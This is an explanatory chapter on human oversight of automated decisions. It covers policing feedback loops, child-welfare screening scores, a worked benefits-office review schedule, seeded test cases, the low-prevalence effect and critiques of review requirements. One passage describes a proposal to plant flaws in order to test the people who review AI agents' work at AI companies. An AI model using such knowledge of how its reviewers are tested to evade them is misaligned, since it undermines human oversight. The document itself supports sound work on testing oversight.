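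When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of police visits depends on the urn's starting balls and on luck, so it does not show that the areas are alike. When an officer finds crime on 10 percent of visits to one area and 11 percent of visits to the other, he eventually goes only to the second, because a few extra finds there lead to extra visits, which lead to more finds. If police time matched the crime rates, the second area would get about 52 percent of it.

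The researchers also simulated the urn with data from Oakland, California, comparing the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the one with the most incidents should have received 56.7 percent of the visits. When the simulation used only crimes that officers discovered themselves, it moved towards sending every visit there.

Comparing rates instead of counts fixes this. In the benefits office, 60 cases found in 600 audits and 40 in 400 are both rates of 10 percent, so the groups deserve equal attention. Ensign and colleagues get the same result by discarding records. If an area receives 60 percent of police visits, they drop 60 percent of the crimes found there. The same method would leave the benefits office with 24 cases in each group.

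The office can't estimate a group's fraud rate without auditing that group, so it should reserve some random audits for every group. These audits will find fewer frauds in groups with lower rates. If the true rates were 10 percent in A and 4 percent in B, 1,000 audits a month in A would find 100 frauds, and moving 100 of those audits to B would reduce the total to 94. Losing six finds a month seems acceptable if it lets the office notice a change in B. Four finds in 100 audits are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 10 percent, so the office should combine several months of results before changing how it divides audits between the groups.

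It is debatable how far such loops distort real policing. The Oakland results come from simulations of drug crime, which officers mostly discover by looking for it, whereas victims usually report burglaries themselves, wherever the police are. In the urn model, residents' reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. But Ensign and colleagues assume that both reports and discoveries follow the true crime rate. They acknowledge that real reporting is uneven and that their repair might fail without this assumption. Commercial systems may also use more information than incident counts. The proof is good evidence that this way of updating a model is unsafe, but it doesn't show that any particular police force has a runaway loop. The benefits office has more reason to worry if it discovers most fraud through its own audits and gets few tips from the public.

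### The screeners who overrode faulty scores

Allegheny County's call screeners corrected many of their software's errors, though they learned little about outcomes. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which summarises a family's records in a risk score from 1 to 20. Screeners need a supervisor's approval to dismiss reports flagged as highest risk.

For a time, faulty database queries gave the tool some wrong inputs, so screeners saw some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners referred 66 percent of all flagged reports for investigation, but only 57 percent of those the recalculated score wouldn't have flagged. Among reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they referred almost 60 percent of those with understated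 scores and about 30 percent of the rest. Among the investigated reports in that range, the county opened a case for the family in more than half of those with understated scores and 15 percent of the rest.

The screeners were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Most of the errors were small, and a "faulty" score was one that differed from the model's intended output, which could itself be wrong about a child. The researchers couldn't test why the screeners did well. Their most plausible explanation is that the screeners could hear the allegations and look up the family's records themselves, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. This explanation supports giving caseworkers evidence that doesn't pass through the software. It also suggests that new staff who have never worked without a score may not do as well.

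The overrides helped individual children but didn't repair the queries. Screeners sent about 30 percent of the lowest-scoring reports for investigation, and reviewing those cases weekly might have led someone to the fault sooner. The study was possible because the county had kept the scores that screeners saw, which nobody could have reproduced later.

Later research suggests that the screeners and the tool improved each other's decisions. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* that using the tool alone would have led to investigations of 67.9 percent of Black children and 50 percent of white children. Screeners using the tool investigated 50.2 and 43.1 percent, reducing the gap from about 18 percentage points to 7. This comparison is hypothetical because the county never meant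 the tool to decide alone.

Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared screeners' decisions before and after the tool arrived. The tool reduced the gap in investigation rates between reports about Black and white children by 3.3 percentage points, from 10.9. The gap fell by 65 percent among the highest-risk reports, though Allegheny County DHS's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, the county's summary of research, gives 83 percent. The rate at which screeners dismissed reports about children whom the authorities later removed from home also fell, by 22 percent for white children and 11 percent for Black children. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool. The study counts a dismissal as an error only if the authorities remove the child within six months, so it leaves out children whose mistreatment nobody discovered.

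Poor records make accuracy hard to judge. Stapleton and colleagues first found that the tool alone was more accurate (51 percent) than screeners using it (46.5 percent). After the county supplied cleaner data, the screeners were more accurate (50.4 percent) than the tool alone (48.4 percent). One problem with the old data was that errors in an identification variable could make one child appear as several. The researchers now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate.

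A randomised trial of a similar tool in another county avoided most of these problems. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, gave screening teams the score for a random set of families and measured harm from hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigated a family. Children whose scores were shown to the teams had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall and were free to ignore the score. Other services could also look for outcomes that are recorded regardless of the decision. The benefits office might use rent arrears, which landlords already record.

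### Who reviews what, and when

A log changes nothing unless someone reads it and has the power to act. The benefits office could start with this schedule.

| Signal | Who reviews it | How often | What triggers a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides, by cause and data source | The supervisor | Before each payment run | Five with the same cause: check the source, and halt that group's suspensions if more than one in five is wrong |
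| Appeal results | An appeals officer, then the caseworker who decided | Weekly | One error that could affect others: search for similar cases |
| Each caseworker's rechecked decisions | The caseworker and her team leader | Monthly | Repeated mistakes of one kind: teach her that failure |
| 400 random suspensions that nobody reviewed | Two caseworkers | Monthly | 17 errors in total, or three with the same cause: find the cause and send such cases to caseworkers |
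| Random audits in each group | The audit team | Monthly, combined every quarter | Rates that differ by more than chance would explain: change the split |
| Suspensions just above the threshold | The managers who set it | Quarterly | More than one in five wrong: raise the threshold |
| Labels that a second person has confirmed | Engineers and an experienced caseworker | Quarterly | A new version does less harm on confirmed cases left out of its training: release it and brief caseworkers |

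The trigger numbers are starting points, and the office should check how often chance alone would reach them. In an ordinary month, the 400 unreviewed suspensions should contain about ten errors, but about one month in 40 they will contain 17 or more. A trigger of 11 would send analysts looking for a new fault nearly every other month. A serious problem can also go unnoticed in the total. The payroll fault that doubled 100 claimants' wages would add only about five errors to the sample, perhaps bringing the count to 15. The analyst would catch it because those five claimants all have the same payroll company.

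## Testing whether the oversight works

An office can follow such a schedule and still not know whether its caseworkers improve the decisions, because appeals and rechecks only show which decisions were wrong. To judge the review itself, the office has to define success, then see how caseworkers handle files whose right answers it already knows.

### What counts as success

An office might want people and software together to be more accurate than the software alone, or at least no less accurate than people alone. It might also want something other than accuracy, such as having a person judge every claim. The same process can meet one of these standards and fail another.

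Suppose the software proposes 10,000 suspensions in a month, and caseworkers would get 900 of those claims wrong if they decided them without it. The money column uses the office's values of £800 for a wrongful suspension, £200 for a fraudulent payment and £5 for a review.

| Process | Wrong decisions | Net benefit over software alone | Claims a person judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 500 | £0 | 0 |
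| Caseworkers review everything | 535 | £93,000 | 10,000 |
| Caseworkers review the 2,000 least certain | 401 | £99,800 | 2,000 |

Reviewing every claim works better than people alone but produces 35 more errors than the software alone. It still saves £93,000 compared with the software, because the errors it adds are fraudulent payments, which cost less than the other kind of error. It is also the only process in which a person judges every claim.

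A manager who chose the standard after seeing the results could call almost any process a success. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that this can happen in audits. They also doubt that checklists are enough, since an auditor can tick "there is a stop button" without learning whether anyone would press it in time. The office should write down its standard before the test and collect the data that standard requires. For example, to compare the process with people working alone, it could recheck the claims that caseworkers decide, as practice, without the software. If the oversight is meant to give claimants reasons, the office could ask a sample of them why their payments stopped and what would restart the payments.

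### Why overrides, minutes and trust prove little

The share of outputs that caseworkers change depends on three things at once:

override rate = c × e + r × (1 − e)

The office's caseworkers change 201 of the 2,000 least certain suspensions, or about 10 percent. They correct 150 errors and make 51 right decisions wrong, a net reduction of 99 errors a month. A team that changed every tenth file without reading it would have almost the same override rate, but it would correct about 30 errors and make 170 right decisions wrong, a net increase of 140 errors a month.

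An override rate near zero is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that the system is perfect or that the caseworker approves everything. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. The EDPS notes that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers judged for themselves.

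*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software development with AI, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a non-zero error rate "is not reviewing". That is too strict for short periods if the machine is very accurate. Equal rates also don't show that the operator is catching the machine's errors. A caseworker who changed a random 15 percent of these files would match the software's error rate but miss 85 percent of its errors.

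Minutes per case can reveal an impossible workload, but they can't show that a review was good. One caseworker may spot two paydays in a month within 40 seconds, while another's recorded time may include a lunch break with the file left open. Reported trust doesn't show the quality of a review either. In the heart-sound trial, doctors lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in a failing AI.

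### Hiding cases with known answers

A seeded case is a test case with a known right answer, placed in the operator's queue. American airport security does this by projecting fictitious weapons onto live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the tester knows. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose similarly planting flaws to test the people who review AI agents' work at AI companies. They found no published test of those reviewers.

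The benefits office could proceed as follows.

1. Take old claims whose right answers two people have confirmed from payslips or bank statements. Change the names and dates. Include right outputs as well as wrong ones, and choose the kinds of error that random checks and appeals have found.
2. Ask an experienced caseworker who isn't taking the test whether the files look real and contain enough evidence to decide.
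3. Put the files in the normal queue at random times, with the usual score and recommendation. Fifty a month among 2,000 real files would be about 2.4 percent of the total.
4. Block every real effect. The software must not send a stop order or a letter, and a tester should answer if the caseworker phones the "claimant". Keep the files out of the training data and the monthly statistics.
5. Decide in advance how to score a request for more documents. It keeps the payment running, but the caseworker hasn't yet found the error, so the office might count it separately.
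6. Divide the wrong outputs she corrected by all the seeded wrong outputs to get c, and the right outputs she reversed by all the seeded right ones to get r.

After seven months the office has results for 350 files. Its caseworkers caught 25 of 50 wrong outputs, so c is 50 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 37 to 63 percent. The interval is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The caseworkers reversed 9 of 300 right outputs, so r is 3 percent, with an interval of about 1.6 to 5.6 percent.

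Whether those rates are good enough depends on which cases caseworkers review. In the full queue, where the software is wrong in 5 percent of cases, a catch rate of 50 percent breaks even at a false reversal rate of 2.6 percent. That figure lies inside the interval for r, so reviewing everything could reduce or increase the total number of errors. Among the 2,000 least certain cases, the break-even rate is 8.8 percent, well above the interval. Even if caseworkers caught only 37 percent of errors, the break-even rate would be 6.5 percent. The test therefore supports having caseworkers review the 2,000 but doesn't show whether they should review everything.

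The cost of the caseworkers' time is a better basis than a bigger test for deciding whether to review everything. If the true rates are 50 and 3 percent, the office would need more than 8,000 seeded correct outputs to show that reviewing everything adds errors, and the difference is only 35 errors in 10,000 cases.

These calculations assume that caseworkers do equally well on certain and uncertain files, so the office should score the two groups separately. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because five people produced all the answers and each person's mistakes tend to be similar.

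Pistillo and colleagues would plant flaws across all of an AI system's activity, including the parts that no person normally sees. This coverage matters in the benefits office too, where only 300 of the 500 errors reach the caseworkers, who catch half of those. The whole process therefore catches 150 of 500 errors, or 30 percent, but a test confined to the caseworkers' queue would give a catch rate of 50 percent.

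### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are more likely to overlook things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did.

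Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analysed 62 comparisons from 29 publications on searches for rare targets. They note that people miss more targets when targets are rare mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one, rather than because they see it less well. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern as novices. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare in baggage searches, people also raise fewer false alarms and decide faster that there is nothing to find.

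If caseworkers behave the same way, both c and r will fall as the software improves. The size of the effect may differ, because reading payslips is different from searching an X-ray image. But the office can't assume that a catch rate measured on last year's software still applies to a version that makes a third as many errors.

Feedback may contribute to the problem. In some experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, people became more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but only if they were told after each answer whether they were right, presumably because this let them learn how rare the targets were. Telling caseworkers about every correct approval could have the same effect, so an office may do better to tell them about the errors they missed.

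A test with far more errors than normal work makes the operator's review look more effective than it is, for two reasons. She finds errors often, so she looks harder and catches a larger share of them than she normally would. Even if her rates stay the same, the total looks better because the test has more errors to catch and fewer right outputs to reverse by mistake. Suppose half of 200 test files are wrong, and she corrects 70 percent of the errors and reverses 10 percent of the right outputs. She cuts the number of errors from 100 to 40. At the same rates, she would raise the number of errors in 10,000 ordinary files from 500 to 1,100.

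Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, measured how adding test cases changes people's performance on the real ones. Their 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. The researchers then added 50 test displays. For about half of the students, every test display contained a T and they were scattered among the real displays, which raised the overall share with a T from 10 to 25 percent. The other students saw the test displays in a single block, and half of these displays contained a T, which raised the overall share to about 17 percent. Both groups found more of the real Ts than without test displays, with no significant rise in false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier version of this method, which used bursts of frequent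 targets, increased false alarms.

In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, people searched for both Ts and Os, and the benefit was greatest for whichever letter appeared more often in the test displays. An office that seeded only four-weekly paydays might therefore make its caseworkers better at spotting those but no better at spotting back pay. Its measured catch rate would then be higher than its real catch rate for the errors it hadn't seeded.

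People may also recognise the tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images from a European airport. The screeners judged 34 percent of the images artificial or unrealistic, for example because a weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lay on top of a small purse. This was true of 65 percent of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8 percent of those with bags.

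Screeners at that airport caught 88 percent of the projected threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of up to 95 percent for baggage screeners. The figures come from different tests, so they don't show how much the projected images overstate performance, but they are a good reason to use more than one kind of test. The benefits office can compare its seeded results with its rechecks of ordinary decisions. If caseworkers catch 50 percent of seeded errors and the rechecks suggest they catch 35 percent of ordinary ones, the seeded errors are probably too easy or recognisable.

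### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that most research finds people unable to do what these policies expect. People follow bad advice from algorithms, reject good advice and often can't tell which is which.

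If reviewers can't reliably catch a system's errors, requiring human review can do harm even when they do their best. Suppose an agency wants to use a system that many people distrust, and the policy allows it because a person can override the result. Critics then find it harder to argue that the agency shouldn't use the system at all, though the errors they feared still occur. When an error comes to light, the agency can blame the person who approved the result.

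Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested because of a false face-recognition match. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" and denied that the technology had failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers had investigated badly, but they hadn't chosen the system.

Green also criticises a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence in that case partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it can change sentences, and then it raises all the concerns that the court hoped discretion would settle. He is equally sceptical of demands for frequent overrides, arguing that officials who don't trust an algorithm without many corrections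 should improve it or stop using it.

Before seeking the democratic approval that Green proposes, an agency would have to show that the task suits an algorithm, that the algorithm is trustworthy and that no fundamental right rules it out. If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would then have to show by experiment that they can. Green suggests starting with members of the public, because such studies are quick and cheap, and then testing the officials who will do the work. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring those officials afterwards. Approval could work as it does in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent to use surveillance technology.

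Green's argument is convincing against a law that requires human review without requiring evidence that it improves decisions. Michigan had staff work on some of its fraud cases, and the agency later reversed 44 percent of the findings in those cases. But research showing that people often review badly doesn't show that they always do. Green himself cites the Allegheny County screeners who overrode many faulty scores, and the same caseworkers can improve decisions in one queue while making them worse in another.

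Green's proposal also holds software to a stricter standard than people. When the evidence is weak, he would usually leave the decision to people, even though their decisions may not have been tested either. If the benefits office's caseworkers get 900 claims wrong by themselves, those errors harm people while the office waits for the software to pass an experiment. A fair test would hold the existing process to the same standard.

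Experiments can also be expensive. Langer and colleagues point out that they need specialists, that their results may not carry over from one setting to another, and that they may need repeating after a software update or a change of staff. For some goals, such as fairness, there may be no agreed right answer to test against. They suggest using a checklist and running an experiment where it leaves doubt. The low-prevalence research adds a reason to keep testing after launch, because an experiment before launch usually contains many more errors than the real work will.

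The legal scholar Johann Laux shares much of the worry about human reviewers and proposes oversight that allows for their failure. Under his idea of "institutionalised distrust", as the EDPS summarises it, an organisation would justify the system, rotate its overseers, involve several people in decisions and let those affected go to court. It would also publish its tests of how well the oversight works. This answers Green only if somebody acts on bad results, because an agency that published a catch rate of 5 percent and changed nothing would be more honest without making its claimants any safer.

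### The 2026 framework

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a framework for describing an oversight arrangement before testing it. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, law and philosophy. In this framework, the measure of oversight is whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and success has three increasingly demanding forms.

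In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection requires the person to find wrong outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy requires the person also to leave right outputs alone, and to do both well enough that people and AI together outperform either alone. A benefits office that reviews everything catches some errors but does not achieve synergy, because it ends up with more errors than the software alone.

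The framework also separates three layers of oversight. A caseworker corrects individual decisions, engineers and managers look for patterns and change the system, and compliance staff enforce the law. An auditor who examines only the caseworker could blame her for a payroll fault that no engineer or manager was looking for.

Gaube and colleagues turned this into a template that records each layer's goals, staff, powers and information, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, filling it in showed that two people shared responsibility so loosely that each might leave a problem to the other. The template is a good way to find such gaps with little effort, but it sets no threshold for adequate oversight, and the paper lists how to evaluate oversight as an open question. An office that fills it in still needs seeded cases or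 rechecks to learn whether the people named in it catch problems.

### Adding review, changing it or withdrawing the system

An auditor can now compare what the office found with what it should do.

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| Unreviewed cases of one kind are wrong more often than the break-even rate | Add review for that kind |
| Caseworkers miss errors although the evidence is on file | Change the screen or the training, or give them more time |
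| Caseworkers miss errors because the evidence isn't on file | Get the evidence first; more reviewers won't help |
| Caseworkers spoil more right decisions than they correct wrong ones | Have a second person confirm reversals, or stop reviewing that group |
| Caseworkers change right and wrong outputs equally often | Stop counting their review as a safeguard, and redesign it |
| Too many wrong decisions get through even with good review | Withdraw the system |
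| The system breaks the law or violates a basic right | Withdraw it, however accurate it is |

One possible change is to add a second reader. If two caseworkers judged each of the 2,000 files independently, and either could stop a suspension, they would catch 75 percent of the errors and wrongly reverse about 6 percent of the right decisions. They would remove about 125 errors a month instead of 99, but would need another 500 hours. These estimates are optimistic, because two people with the same training tend to miss the same things. But seeding the files with test cases isn't a proven substitute for a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it didn't improve sensitivity over double screening.

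Withdrawing a system can be right even when its reviewers are excellent. Suppose a system is wrong in 60 of every 100 suspensions it proposes. Caseworkers catch 48 of the errors and wrongly cancel one of the 40 justified suspensions. Their review is highly valuable by the break-even rule, but of the 51 people whose payments stop, 12 have done nothing wrong. By Green's advice, the office should repair the software or stop using it, and should not cite the reviewers' high catch rate as a reason to continue.

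### Whether testing operators is surveillance

Caseworkers may object that hidden files let managers spy on them. The objection has force, because the office would be recording their answers on tests they can't recognise, and the results could affect their jobs. At many airports in the EU, a screener who falls below a minimum score on projected threats must take remedial training and pass a test before returning to work. A caseworker who feared something similar might cancel justified suspensions to prove that she was paying attention, and the test would then raise r.

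Claimants also have an interest in this. If nobody may test the reviewers, claimants' rent depends on an untested safeguard. The office can respect both interests by telling staff that seeded files exist, without identifying them, and agreeing with staff or their union on what happens to the results. Each caseworker could see her own results first, while managers see the team's figures. The team could also discuss missed cases together. Participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops wanted to exchange views with others doing the same work. After a poor result, managers should also check the time, evidence and instructions they provided.

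Small samples are another reason not to use the scores for discipline. Each of the five caseworkers sees only about ten seeded errors in seven months. Even if each catches half of the errors on average, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one of them will catch two or fewer of her ten. If someone keeps doing badly over several rounds and after more training, the office should move her to other work, because honest claimants lose their payments when she misses an error.
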